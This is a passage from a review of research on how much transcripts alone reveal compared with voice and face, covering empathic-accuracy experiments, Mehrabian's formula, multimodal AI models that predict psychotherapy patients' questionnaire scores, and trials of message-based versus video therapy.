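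Observers were not very good at this task, averaging 6.87 points out of 32. To estimate what chance alone would produce, Hall and Schmid Mast shuffled the answers of 17 observers so that they no longer matched the right excerpts. The shuffled answers averaged 1.89. So when experimenters report that words carry most of the information, they mean most of the fairly small amount that observers pick up.

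### Listening, reading and watching in silence

Gesn and Ickes (1999) were the first to remove channels in this kind of test. One group of observers got the full recording, a second got only the sound, and a third got the picture with a soundtrack filtered to keep the tone of voice but make the words unintelligible. The two groups that could understand the words did about equally well, and far better than the third, which still had some success. Gesn and Ickes concluded that people rely mainly on words.

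As Hall and Schmid Mast point out, each of those versions contained at least two channels, so no observer got only the words. Filtering also distorts the voice and is annoying to listen to, which may have made the third group worse at the task. For their own experiment, they cut 16 excerpts, averaging about 28 seconds, from the conversations of six students. Half ended where the student had reported a thought, and half where the student had reported a feeling. Each of the 197 observers, also students, got one of four versions. Some had to infer both thoughts and feelings, as is usual, and others had to infer only thoughts or only feelings.

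| What observers received | Asked for thoughts and feelings | Asked for thoughts | Asked for feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and picture | 9.06 | 7.29 | 9.00 |
| Sound only | 8.86 | 7.11 | 7.94 |
| Transcript | 6.12 | 6.41 | 6.38 |
| Silent picture | 4.15 | 4.70 | 5.38 |

With the usual instructions, listeners did almost as well as people who could also see, and readers did significantly worse than both. On a scale where shuffled answers score zero and people with sound and picture score 100%, listeners scored 97% and readers about 60%.

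Readers also scored higher than people who watched in silence, but the difference was not significant in Hall and Schmid Mast's test, which allows for the number of comparisons. Readers did score higher under all three sets of instructions. Overall, the 64 readers averaged 6.3 and the 45 silent viewers 4.8. By a simple test, a gap this large would occur in about one study in a hundred if there were no real difference. Readers probably have an advantage over silent viewers, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that they do worse than listeners.

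The readers matter most for judging a transcript-only model, because only they had the same information as the model. Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009), in *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, summarise the two earlier experiments as showing that verbal information alone did about as well as verbal and visual information together. That is true of the sound recording, which includes the voice, but not of the transcript. A therapist who talks to a patient by telephone may therefore lose little, while someone who reads a transcript of the call loses considerably more.

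Readers may do worse than listeners partly because reading a transcript is a harder mental task, as Hodges and Kezer (2021) note in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, and not only because they miss the voice. A student who has to keep track of two speakers on paper may get less out of the same words. Researchers could test this by having a synthetic voice read the transcript aloud in a flat tone, which would make the task easier without restoring the speaker's own voice. Hall and Schmid Mast did not include such a group. Language models hardly have this problem because text is their normal input, so the gap between readers and listeners may overstate what a model loses.

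In another respect, the readers in the experiment had an advantage over models. Their transcripts were accurate and marked the right speaker, whereas models usually get speech recognition output that contains errors.

### Thoughts and feelings

Most people expect to learn about feelings from the face and voice, and about thoughts from words. When Hall and Schmid Mast asked 19 adults who were not psychologists what nonverbal cues express, ten said feelings more than thoughts, nine said both equally, and nobody said thoughts more.

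The results partly fit this expectation. The four groups did not differ significantly when observers had to infer only thoughts. When they had to infer only feelings, people with sound and picture did best, and readers' lead over silent viewers shrank to one point. On the eight excerpts that actually ended in a feeling, these readers scored 3.38 out of 16, silent viewers 2.94, and people with sound and picture 5.20.

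The scoring may favour words, though, because the filmed students described their thoughts and feelings in words after hearing themselves talk, and the observers had to answer in words. Zaki and colleagues avoided the second problem by using a slider. Eleven people talked on film about good and bad events in their lives, then watched the recordings and moved the slider continuously between "very negative" and "very positive" to show how they had felt. The 93 observers used the slider in the same way to rate how the speakers felt. Accuracy was the correlation between the two sets of ratings over time.

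Observers reached an average correlation of 0.47 with sound and picture, 0.31 with sound only, and 0.21 with picture only. They still did better with sound than with picture, so the earlier result doesn't depend on written answers. But adding the picture to the sound now helped a good deal, which it had not done in the experiments on thoughts and feelings together.

Zaki and colleagues took the group with sound and picture from their earlier study, so participants were not randomly assigned between that group and the others. They also had no group that only read the words, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the words. The slider also doesn't measure quite the same ability as written guesses. Hodges and colleagues mention a study that used both methods with the same people and found no correlation between the scores.

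Zaki and colleagues also found that when people talked about bad experiences, observers without sound more accurately read the emotions of those who had described themselves as emotionally expressive. Expressiveness made no such difference for good experiences. People also showed emotion more strongly when recalling good events (2.75 on a scale from 0 to 6) than bad ones (2.11), which fits the idea that most of us have learned not to display distress. Much of the talk in therapy is about distress, so the face may be least informative with reserved patients, the ones a therapist could most use help in reading.

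Kraus (2017), in *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy*, concluded from five experiments that people judge emotions better from the voice alone than from voice and picture together. Flykt, Dewari and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm*, suggest this may be because people control their faces better than their voices, so someone who smiles through a sad story can mislead a viewer more than a listener. But *Voice-only does not meaningfully improve detection of emotions* (2018) reanalysed Kraus's data and concluded that the advantage was too small to matter in practice. Kraus's own supplementary analysis, which used a different measure of accuracy, found no significant difference in three of the five experiments.

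Adding the picture to the sound clearly helped in one experiment, made little difference in two and may have done slight harm in others. The advantage of sound over picture is much more consistent.

### When the words give little away

Some tests of social judgement produce the opposite result, with nonverbal behaviour mattering more than words. Hall and Schmid Mast cite two such tests, both of which use conversations whose words don't settle the question. In one, the Situational Interpretations Test, the observer might have to decide which of two people has authority over the other. Its creators gave some people only a typed transcript and concluded that the words did not contribute to accuracy.

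Hall and Schmid Mast suggest that people go to the words first and turn to other cues when the words are uninformative or plainly contradicted. If so, the voice and face matter more in therapy when the patient is talking less openly. A patient who says "I was furious with her, and then I felt guilty" has told the therapist most of what an observer could hope to guess, but a therapist who hears "It was a normal weekend" would have to rely more on the voice and face.

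Hodges and Kezer looked at how far the words help when people are not saying what they think. They had 326 American students watch interviews with nine men who had grown up in the Middle East and guess the men's thoughts. The students' guesses were more accurate when they stuck closer to what the man was saying. This held even when he was thinking about something else, although the effect was then smaller. One man, for example, said that he didn't like to describe himself, but he was thinking about an idea he had had recently. Overall, the guesses were still poor, with accuracy averaging only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

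These experiments provide little evidence about replies like the flat "I'm fine", in which the voice conflicts with the words. Zaki and colleagues note that the people they filmed may have spoken in a tone that matched their words, so the two would have carried the same information, and that other studies should test what happens when they conflict.

### Where the 93% comes from

The popular claim that 93% of communication is nonverbal comes from two small experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published in 1967. Both tested how people interpret conflicting signals. In the first, with Morton Wiener, listeners heard single words with a positive, neutral or negative meaning, spoken in a positive, neutral or negative tone, and judged the speaker's attitude. The tone affected their judgements more than the meaning did. In the second, with Susan Ferris, people heard the word "maybe"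 in three different tones while looking at photographs of faces with different expressions. The face affected their judgements about one and a half times as much as the tone did.

Mehrabian combined the results in a formula for how much a speaker seems to like someone:

perceived liking = 7% words + 38% voice + 55% face

In Mehrabian's formula, voice and face together account for 93% of how people judge liking from a single word. The researchers chose the word "maybe" because it reveals almost nothing about liking. The formula doesn't estimate how much of a conversation's content is nonverbal. A patient's face can't show, for example, that her landlord has given her until Friday to leave. Mehrabian has said that the formula applies only when people are communicating feelings or attitudes.

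These experiments also did not measure accuracy, because they collected listeners' impressions without a report from the speaker to check them against. Listeners can agree that a speaker sounds unfriendly and still be wrong, for example when the speaker has a cold.

Still, the experiments suggest that in the narrow case where a friendly word comes in an unfriendly tone, listeners mostly go by the tone. The voice AI systems that Bartelds and colleagues tested relied mostly on the words instead.

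### Feeling understood

In the experiments on empathic accuracy, observers try to work out what someone else is thinking or feeling. Patients also judge whether their therapist understands and cares about them, and nonverbal behaviour seems to matter much more for that judgement.

Haase and Tepper (1972) had 26 counsellors rate how empathic a counsellor appeared in 48 short scenes. The scenes combined more or less empathic words with different amounts of eye contact, leaning forwards or backwards, facing towards or away from the client, and sitting nearer or farther away. The nonverbal cues together accounted for slightly more than twice as much of the variation in the ratings as the words did. Dowell and Berman (2013) varied a therapist's eye contact and lean on film, and viewers thought the therapist more empathic with more eye contact and a forward lean.

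A two-to-one ratio from such an experiment does not carry over directly to therapy, because each channel's share depends on how much the researchers vary it. They can make the body language range from warm to almost rude and the words only from kind to fairly kind, or the other way round. A therapist who responded to a patient's grief with a question about parking would seem cold even if she leaned forward. The raters were also watching a scene, and were not patients who had just been talking about their own lives.

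*Eyes on you* (Wever, van Houtum and colleagues, 2022) hints at how the two kinds of judgement can differ. In the study, 107 parents watched ten films of people telling happy or sad stories and rated the speakers' feelings with a dial, while an eye tracker recorded where the parents looked. Their ratings were fairly accurate, with an average correlation of 0.53, but looking more at the speaker's eyes made no significant difference to accuracy. How much the parents looked at the eyes was related to how empathic they said they were or had felt. Wever and colleagues suggest that eye contact may serve mainly to signal empathy, but they couldn't test this because the people on film couldn't know who was looking at them.

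A therapist may therefore learn little from looking into a patient's eyes, yet the patient may feel better understood because of it. Both matter in therapy, but they affect different uses of a transcript. A model that tries to infer a patient's thoughts has a good part of the information, as Hall and Schmid Mast's readers did. A model that rates the therapist's empathy, as in the work of Chen and colleagues, lacks much of what would shape the patient's own impression. For example, a transcript would not show that a therapist glanced at the clock while saying all the right things.

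That kind of score can still be useful. Haase and Tepper's counsellors took some notice of the words, and a supervisor may want to know whether a trainee reflects back what patients say, which a transcript shows. But the score is not a measure of how understood the patient felt.

### Strangers on film and patients in the room

Nearly all the observers in these experiments were students or other volunteers watching strangers for a few minutes at most. A therapist has training, knows the patient and can respond, and each of these may change how much the therapist learns from nonverbal behaviour.

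Training as a therapist seems to make little difference to how accurately people infer a speaker's thoughts and feelings. Flykt and colleagues tested 101 professionals: 34 trained therapists with an average of 13 years in practice, 36 people from other helping professions such as nursing, and 31 from unrelated fields. Participants watched or listened to people describing a bad experience in a simulated therapy session, and wrote down what they believed the speaker was thinking and feeling. With sound and picture, the therapists averaged 7.2 points for thoughts and 15.8 for feelings, while people from unrelated fields averaged 8.5 and 15.5. Flykt and colleagues found no sign that the therapists were better at the task.

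All three groups scored higher with sound and picture than with sound alone. The therapists, for example, averaged 15.8 for feelings with both and 12.4 with sound alone. However, each participant watched two clips and listened to two different ones, in a fixed order, so the clips with a picture may have been easier to judge.

Knowing the patient is probably more important, and none of these experiments tested its effect. Hall and Schmid Mast suggest that nonverbal cues are less useful in everyday conversation because they are ambiguous and may be peculiar to the person. A stranger who sees a man rub his neck can't tell whether he is anxious or stiff, but a therapist who has watched him do it whenever they discuss his father may have a fairly good idea. If therapists learn to read their patients like this, experiments with strangers underestimate what the face and voice contribute.

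But familiarity also helps people understand words. Someone who knows that a patient's brother drinks will understand "He came round on Sunday" differently from a stranger. A model can get some of that knowledge from transcripts of earlier sessions, whereas the readers in the experiment had about half a minute of conversation between people they knew nothing about.

Patients may also differ from the students, who had little reason to hide boredom while arguing about films for two dollars. A patient may have strong reasons to hide shame, or anger at the therapist, and may choose words carefully. The experiments on empathic accuracy probably overstate how far words can be trusted at such moments. How much the voice or face would reveal is also uncertain, because people can control those to some extent.

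*Empathy for pain persists across live two-way video interactions* provides some evidence on whether it matters that the observers watched recordings. Observers in that study rated how much pain another person was in, either during a live video call or from a recording. Their ratings correlated with the person's own at 0.65 live and 0.64 recorded. However, pain is a simple feeling that people can rate on a scale, and it is easier to judge than a thought about one's marriage.

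A therapist in a live session can also ask the patient what they are thinking or feeling. In the experiments, an observer who was unsure whether a student was bored had to write down a guess and move on to the next excerpt. When a patient says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, the therapist only needs to notice enough to ask again, even if she can't tell what is wrong, and a transcript would record the patient's answer. The experiments measure how often observers name the right thought or feeling, but not how often they notice that they should ask a question.

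## Predicting patients' scores from text, voice and video

The experiments in the last section took a channel away from human observers. Researchers can do the same with computer models by training one on the words of a session, another on the words and voice, and a third on the words, voice and face, then comparing their predictions. They can use real therapy sessions and check the predictions against the patients' own questionnaires.

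### One clinic, 106 sessions

*Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* (Hallmen, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used 106 recorded sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy with 88 patients and 53 therapists at a university clinic in south-west Germany. Nearly half of the patients had depression or another mood disorder. One camera faced the patient, another the therapist, and a microphone hung from the ceiling.

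The models predicted nine questionnaire scores for each session. For each score, the last column gives the correlation between predicted and actual values for the best model that Hallmen and colleagues found.

| Score | Who filled it in, and when | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms in the past week, overall | Patient, before | 0.490 |
| Depression symptoms | Patient, before | 0.493 |
| Anxiety symptoms | Patient, before | 0.262 |
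| Well-being, five-point scale | Patient, before | 0.337 |
| Well-being, 0 to 100 | Patient, before | 0.404 |
| Patient's negative mood in the session | Patient, after | 0.366 |
| Patient's positive mood in the session | Patient, after | 0.447 |
| Patient's negative mood in the session | Therapist, after | 0.403 |
| Patient's positive mood in the session | Therapist, after | 0.456 |

All nine scores come from the day of the session, so the models estimated how patients were doing that day. They did not predict whether patients later got better, although the paper calls the task outcome prediction.

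### From a recording to a prediction

Hallmen and colleagues ran existing software on each channel without retraining it. For the text, a version of Whisper transcribed the session, other software identified who was speaking, and a language model called XLM-T scored how negative or positive the words were, from −1 to 1. For the voice, one program estimated how pleasant, excited and dominant the speaker sounded, and another calculated standard acoustic measures. For the face, EmoNet estimated the emotion in each video frame.

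These models also produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the input inside the model. An embedding can contain information that the model's final score leaves out. Here the embeddings had 768 numbers for text, 1,024 for voice and 256 for the face.

The software produced new values 25 times a second, or about 75,000 sets in a 50-minute session, but each questionnaire gave only one score. The researchers therefore reduced each series to its average, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and median. Even so, the embeddings alone came to 10,240 numbers per session (five statistics for each of 2,048 values), and there were only 106 sessions to learn from.

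With so many inputs, an ordinary regression would fit the training data perfectly and predict new patients badly. The method that did best overall was ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣw²

where y is the actual score, ŷ is the predicted score, and λ sets the penalty for large weights. The penalty keeps the model from relying heavily on any single number that happens to match the scores. Hallmen and colleagues also trained neural networks to learn which moments of a session mattered. Their final network averaged a correlation of 0.222, compared with 0.281 for the simpler approach when each had to use one fixed set-up for all nine scores.

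To test the models on unseen patients, the team divided the patients into five groups, trained on four and predicted the scores of the fifth. They repeated this until every group had been the test group, then averaged the five correlations. They kept each patient's sessions in the same group because a model could otherwise have learned to recognise someone's face or voice and repeat the score from that person's other session.

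### What the voice and face added

The table shows the average correlation over the nine scores, using the patient's data only.

| Channels | Average correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.313 | 10% |
| Audio and text | 0.337 | 11% |
| Video and text | 0.392 | 15% |
| Audio, video and text | 0.406 | 16% |

Text was the best single channel, and every combination did better than any channel alone. Adding voice and face to the text raised the variance explained by about seven percentage points, nearly all of it from the face.

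This is a large improvement relative to text alone, but it makes little difference to the prediction for any one patient. If scores on a questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points, guessing the average for everybody would typically be off by 10 points. With a correlation of 0.313 the typical error is 9.5 points, and with 0.406 it is 9.1. The difference is also small if a clinic wants to know which patients are more distressed than average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 60 of every 100 patients whom the text model puts above average will be above average, compared with about 63 when the model uses all three channels.

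The face helped more than the voice, which is surprising because human observers usually learn more from sound than from the picture. This may be because the observers had to guess a passing thought or feeling, while most of these scores cover a week of symptoms or the mood of a whole session. Depressed patients tend to show less expression for long stretches, and a camera records that even while the therapist is talking. The voice may also have helped less because a single ceiling microphone picked up both speakers.

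Hallmen and colleagues suggest that clinics choose their equipment based on how well each kind of data predicts patients' scores. A clinic that keeps only transcripts would retain much of the usable information, and one that can add a camera would gain more from the video than from analysing the sound.

### The best of 380,000 attempts

The figures in both tables are probably too high because the researchers tried many models and reported the best one for each score. They varied the type of model, the features, the amount of smoothing and the part of the session, and trained about 380,000 combinations in the first three rounds alone. For example, the middle third of the session worked best for one measure of well-being, while the 15 minutes before the closing minutes worked best for patients' positive mood.

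Picking the best of many results favours the lucky ones. With 106 sessions, the correlation for a model with no predictive ability varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The best of 1,000 independent models like this would reach about 0.32. The combinations tested were mostly slight variations on one another, so the inflation must be smaller than this. Hallmen and colleagues also limited it by choosing the combinations whose results were consistent across the five groups of patients, not simply those with the highest results.

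Their own check suggests how large the effect is. When a single combination was used for all nine scores, the average correlation fell from 0.406 to 0.281, which corresponds to about 8% of the variance. Some of the advantage of separate combinations may be real, since different scores may need different settings. A clinic using the method on new patients would probably get an average correlation between these two figures, and possibly a lower one if its patients or recordings are different.

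The same problem affects the comparison between channels. Combining text, voice and face gives researchers more sets of features to choose from than using text alone, and so more chances of a lucky result. The paper doesn't compare the channels with one fixed combination, so the advantage of adding the face could be smaller than it looks.

The uncertainty is also large. By Hallmen and colleagues' formula, the 95% interval for a typical score runs from about 0.18 to 0.44 with text alone and from about 0.31 to 0.50 with text, voice and face, so the ranges overlap considerably. The researchers planned formal tests of two comparisons, and the gain from adding voice and face to text was not one of them.

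### A sentiment model as the text channel

Other choices in the study probably made the text look less informative than it is. XLM-T began as a model for judging the sentiment of Twitter posts. If a patient says "I've stopped answering the phone", a sentiment score might be close to neutral because the sentence has no emotional words, but a therapist would recognise a possible sign of depression. XLM-T's embedding may capture some of this. A current large language model, which Hallmen and colleagues did not try on these transcripts, would probably capture more and could connect the remark with something the patient said half an hour earlier.

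Words alone can probably predict symptoms better than they did in Hallmen and colleagues' study. Lalk and colleagues predicted patients' symptom scores from transcripts alone with a correlation of 0.50, about the same as the 0.490 that Hallmen and colleagues got for overall symptoms with text, voice and video together. The two studies used different questionnaires, and Lalk and colleagues had five times as many sessions and used transcripts typed by people. Still, if words alone can reach 0.50, the voice and face may have less to add.

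Errors in the transcripts may also have lowered the text results. In *Development and validation of large language model rating scales*, Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues compared the same kind of automatic transcript with human transcripts of 342 sessions. They used the same camera and microphone models as Hallmen and colleagues, and the recordings appear to come from the same clinic. The average word error rate was about 27%, far worse than in the small sample studied by Ong and colleagues, where 97% to 99% of words were correct. A measure of similarity in meaning was still high, at 0.90 out of 1. Such errors affect any transcript-only model that works from these recordings, but better speech recognition software would reduce them without adding sound or picture to the analysis.

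Eberhardt and colleagues also had a fairly small large language model, Llama 3.1 8B, rate transcripts of 1,131 sessions with 155 patients on 120 statements about how engaged the patient was. They kept the eight statements that worked best. The resulting score correlated at −0.304 with symptoms at session 25 (about 9% of the variance), so patients who seemed more engaged tended to have fewer symptoms. This figure is not directly comparable with the others, because the score measures engagement and the symptoms were usually recorded about ten sessions later. The result shows that a language model's ratings of engagement can be related to later symptoms even when the transcripts are full of errors.

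To find out how much the face adds, someone would have to run a current language model on the 106 transcripts and see whether the video still improved the predictions.

### Adding the therapist

Hallmen and colleagues expected information about the therapist to improve the predictions, but it made them worse. The average correlation was 0.406 when the model used only the patient's features, 0.336 when it used both people's and 0.285 when it used only the therapist's. In such a small study, even useful information can lower accuracy, because each extra input makes the model more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

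A model given data from the therapist alone predicted the patient's scores almost as well (0.313) as a model given the patient's words. The therapist may simply be responding to what the patient says, as the interviewers may have been in the studies of suicide risk.

The design could not detect anything that happens between the two people, such as nonverbal synchrony or the timing of the therapist's responses, because it reduced each session to averages, minimums and other summaries. Suppose that in one session the therapist's face softens two seconds after the patient's eyes fill with tears. In another, it softens just as much, but 20 minutes after the tears, while the patient is talking about parking. The summaries would be the same for both sessions. Hallmen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn against concluding that therapists' behaviour doesn't matter clinically.

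### A model trained on the face

Some of the same psychologists had already used ratings of these sessions to train a model on video alone. For *Validation and application of the Non-Verbal Behavior Analyzer* (Terhürne, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022), four psychology graduates watched sessions with the sound on and moved a mouse wheel to rate, moment by moment, how positive or negative the patient's emotion was and how aroused the patient seemed. They had 30 hours of training, and their ratings agreed fairly well (Cronbach's alpha of 0.74 and 0.73, where 1 is perfect consistency). The 2022 paper reports 105 rated videos from 105 patients, while the later paper reports 106 from 88 patients.

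According to Hallmen and colleagues, when a patient's words and nonverbal expression disagreed, the raters gave priority to what they could see and hear, such as the face and the tone of voice. A patient who said "I'm fine" in a flat voice would therefore get a negative rating. A transcript-only model tested against these ratings would lose points at such moments. Labels made from transcripts have the opposite bias, because they favor the words.

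Terhürne and colleagues trained models on the patient's face and on the patient's body, then compared the models' predictions with the raters' scores for 50 new patients. The best face model correlated with the raters at 0.37 on whether the emotion was positive or negative, and at 0.44 on arousal. The two body models' correlations were close to zero on whether the emotion was positive or negative (0.05 and −0.03), and were 0.31 and 0.20 on arousal. Body movement apparently gives some information about how worked up a person is, but very little about whether the feeling is pleasant.

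The researchers then applied the face model to 128 patients and compared its average for each session with questionnaires. Therapists reported more sadness (r = −0.18), shame (−0.23) and anxiety (−0.21) in their patients when the model rated the patients' faces as more negative. The model's averages had no significant relation to the patients' own ratings of the same emotions. The links with therapists' ratings are also weak. The researchers tested 28 correlations, using two measures from the face and seven emotions rated by both patient and therapist. Four were significant, and one or two would be expected by chance.

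Terhürne and colleagues had expected a closer match with therapists, because outside observers had trained the model and therapists also see patients from outside. They argue that patients with mental disorders often have difficulty recognising their own emotions, so the software may capture something that self-reports miss. That is possible, but the same results would appear if the software were picking up how patients look to others, whatever they feel, and these data can't separate the two explanations.

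More negative facial expressions also predicted more anxiety symptoms, in the same session and over the next two, although one of the three results fell just short of significance (p = 0.066). They did not predict depression symptoms. Terhürne and colleagues thought this made sense because anxiety shows more openly. In the later study, which combined facial expressions with other channels, depression was the easiest score to predict and anxiety the hardest. The studies' methods differ a lot, which may explain the reversal, but with around 100 patients it could also be chance.

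### What patients do not report

Hallmen and colleagues also used the human ratings of emotion as an extra source of information. On their own, the ratings predicted the nine scores with an average correlation of 0.394. Adding them to text, voice and face raised the average from 0.406 to 0.448, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.098). Researchers may therefore not need to pay people to rate whole sessions in real time.

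However, the comparison only covers what somebody wrote on a questionnaire. Patients supplied seven of the nine scores, and therapists supplied the other two, which rated the patient's mood. If a patient was angry with the therapist but marked the anger as 0 out of 100, the correct answer in the data is 0. A model would then score better by relying on the patient's polite words than by detecting the anger in their face.

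People are probably most likely to leave out what they are ashamed of, what they fear the therapist will act on, and what they haven't noticed in themselves. We therefore can't tell from the study how much a transcript misses about these things, and the gain of seven percentage points could be too low for this reason, even if it is too high for others. Asking therapists helps only partly, because they can see more than the patient reports but still base their view partly on what the patient tells them.

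Most patients also contributed only one session. The models learned to tell more distressed people from less distressed people, and Hallmen and colleagues say they cannot separate these differences between people from changes within one person. The results therefore don't show how well voice and face would reveal a bad week in a patient the model already had data on.

### Distress in acted sessions

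In *CBT-Audio*, Hu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined single replies rather than whole sessions. They took 1,802 patient replies from 96 YouTube demonstrations of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which an actor, a trainee or a clinician plays the patient. Ten models that can process sound rated the distress in each reply from 1 (calm) to 5 (overwhelmed). Each model rated the replies from the transcript alone, from the sound alone and from both together, always with the text of the three previous turns. The table shows the average distance between the ratings and the correct answer, so lower is better.

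| Model | Transcript | Sound | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Kimi-Audio | 1.13 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Average of all ten models | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

Adding sound to the transcript improved the predictions of eight of the ten models, significantly so for the four listed here. But on average the error fell by only about 0.03 points on a five-point scale. Sound alone was significantly better than the transcript for three models and significantly worse for three.

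The small gain is notable because the method of producing the correct answers favoured sound. Hu and colleagues had another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-audio 1.5, listen to each reply and describe the patient's emotional state, including the tone and pace of the voice, then converted each description into a numerical label. As a check, five experts rated 194 of the replies, and their consensus was within one point of the label for 81% of them. That is a loose standard on a five-point scale, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44).

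Individual cases show that the voice can help or mislead a model. In one, a patient says that she can't be bothered to try any more, and her voice is close to tears. Her distress was labeled 5. Qwen3-Omni rated it 3 from the transcript and 4 with the sound. In another, a patient finishes a hard exercise and says "I feel proud" with a lift in her voice. Two of the three models shown correctly rated her distress 1 from the transcript, but all three rated it 3 from the sound alone, perhaps because they mistook strong feeling for distress.

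In a third case, a patient was rating how anxious imagined situations would make her, and laughed as she said "That's a nine." The label was 1, because she sounded calm. That label is reasonable as a measure of how upset she was at that moment, but a therapist planning her treatment would care about her rating of nine. Actors may also express distress more clearly than real patients, who often try to hide it.

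### Talk about changing

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change, for example to drink less. Researchers who study it sort what clients say into "change talk" (in favour of changing), "sustain talk" (in favour of carrying on as before) and everything else. The client's voice could matter for this sorting because "I suppose I could try" can be a promising start or a polite refusal.

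Han, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction*, had Qwen3-Omni sort 898 utterances from five sessions with college students into categories. For each utterance, the model answered four prompts three times each, and the most common of the 12 answers was used. One prompt focused on the wording, one on the voice, and two on comparing the categories. The version that received only the transcript omitted the voice prompt.

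The researchers report accuracy and macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and then averages the results, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| What the model received | Prompts | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 3 | 50.7% | 43.5% |
| Sound | 3, without the one about the voice | 50.8% | 44.2% |
| Sound | 4 | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| Sound and transcript | 4 | 54.7% | 50.2% |

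Han and colleagues conclude that sound is important by comparing the transcript version with the four-prompt sound version. With the same three prompts, however, sound and transcript did almost equally well. The fourth prompt helped, but removing any of the other prompts from the sound version also lowered its macro-F1, to between 40.8% and 44.6%. The benefit may therefore come from more prompts and more votes rather than from attention to the voice.

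The combination did best, with a macro-F1 nearly seven points higher than the transcript's. That is more encouraging, but the test covered only five sessions, and the researchers had chosen recordings that were easy to match to their transcripts. None of the versions is accurate enough to replace a human coder. Labeling every utterance "everything else" would have been right 44% of the time.

An older system, *M3TCM* (2024), combined text, sound and the preceding conversation, and classified therapists' utterances with an F1 of 0.83, against 0.72 for the best earlier system. It also learned to classify therapists' and clients' utterances together, which earlier systems had not done, so the sound explains only part of the improvement.

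### Therapist technique and the alliance

Some studies combine sound and text without measuring what each contributes. BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Large Audio-Language Models with LoRA for Precise Temporal Localization*, trained a model to find where the phases of prolonged exposure begin and end. In this treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients repeatedly recount the traumatic event in detail, and supervisors want to know whether therapists keep to the prescribed stages. On 308 real sessions, the model's average error was 5.3 seconds. It had to find each boundary within a 30-second stretch known to contain it, so always guessing the middle would have been off by 7.5 seconds on average. The researchers did not test a version that used only the transcript. To create the correct answers, they had a language model mark the transcripts and trained raters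 check the results, so the words may have been enough for most of the task.

*Multimodal Assessment of Therapeutic Alliance* (Rubin, Hickson and colleagues, 2025) is a rare attempt to predict the alliance from different channels. Trainee therapists took turns playing therapist and client in 27 sessions of 15 minutes, wearing glasses that tracked their gaze and recorded sound. The researchers measured how gaze at the other person's face and the timing of speech were coordinated, and separately analysed the client's language.

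| Who rated the alliance | Variance explained by gaze and timing of speech | Variance explained by the client's language |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 20% | 36% |
| Therapist | 42% | Not tested |

Clients rated the alliance higher when their sentences were more complex and when the emotional tone of their words varied more. Rubin and colleagues suggest that therapists are more aware of the flow of the conversation, which would explain why gaze and timing matched the therapists' ratings better.

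The sample is too small for this result to be reliable. The gaze and timing analysis used five measures to explain 27 ratings, and five random measures would explain about 19% of the variance in a sample of that size. The 20% for clients is therefore about what chance would produce, and the other two figures are too high for the same reason. Unlike Hallmen and colleagues, Rubin and colleagues did not test their predictions on people left out of the analysis.

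## Trials of therapy delivered without face or voice

Researchers can also remove faces, or both faces and voices, from the treatment itself. They randomly assign some patients to meet a therapist in person and others to talk to one by phone, exchange written messages with one, or type to a chatbot, then compare the groups' outcomes. Unlike the observers who watched filmed strangers, the therapist or chatbot in these trials can ask about anything unclear.

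### Messages or weekly video

*Message-Based vs Video-Based Psychotherapy for Depression* (Pullmann, Rouvere and colleagues, 2025) compared written messages with video calls in 850 American adults with depression, 423 on messages and 427 on video. Seventy-six licensed therapists treated them through Talkspace, an online therapy company. Patients in the message group wrote by text or email whenever they wanted, and therapists answered between 15 minutes and 14 hours later. Patients in the video group had a call of 30 to 45 minutes each week.

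The main measure was the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, scored from 0 to 27. Patients started with an average of 15.0, which is moderate to moderately severe. They counted as responders if their score fell by at least half or, when recent scores were missing, if the therapist judged them much improved. A score below 5 counted as remission.

From week 6, responders carried on as before, and the researchers randomly assigned the other 501 patients to messages plus either weekly or monthly video calls. The trial therefore compares messages alone with video alone only in the first five weeks.

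| Result | Started on messages | Started on video |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged by week 5 | 13.2% | 21.3% |
| Responded by week 5 | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| In remission by week 5 | 21.1% | 16.5% |
| Responded at week 12 | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| In remission at week 12 | 31.4% | 30.3% |

Only the difference in disengagement is statistically significant. The week 5 response rates leave out 151 patients whom the researchers didn't evaluate, mostly because they had participated too little. If all patients are counted, 24.8% of the message group and 21.8% of the video group responded. By week 12, about 70% of the patients in each group had received both formats, so the later figures are barely relevant to therapy without face or voice.

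Among the patients evaluated at week 5, the response rate was 1.2 percentage points higher with messages than with video, with a 95% interval of roughly −5 to 8. Messages could be slightly worse than video, but a large disadvantage over five weeks is unlikely. The researchers had expected messages to do better, because patients can write when they need help and reread the answers later.

Seeing the therapist more often didn't help the patients who had not responded at first. Among those who started on messages, 31.3% of patients given weekly video calls and 34.0% of those given monthly calls had responded by week 12. None of them stayed on messages alone, so the trial can't show whether adding video helped.

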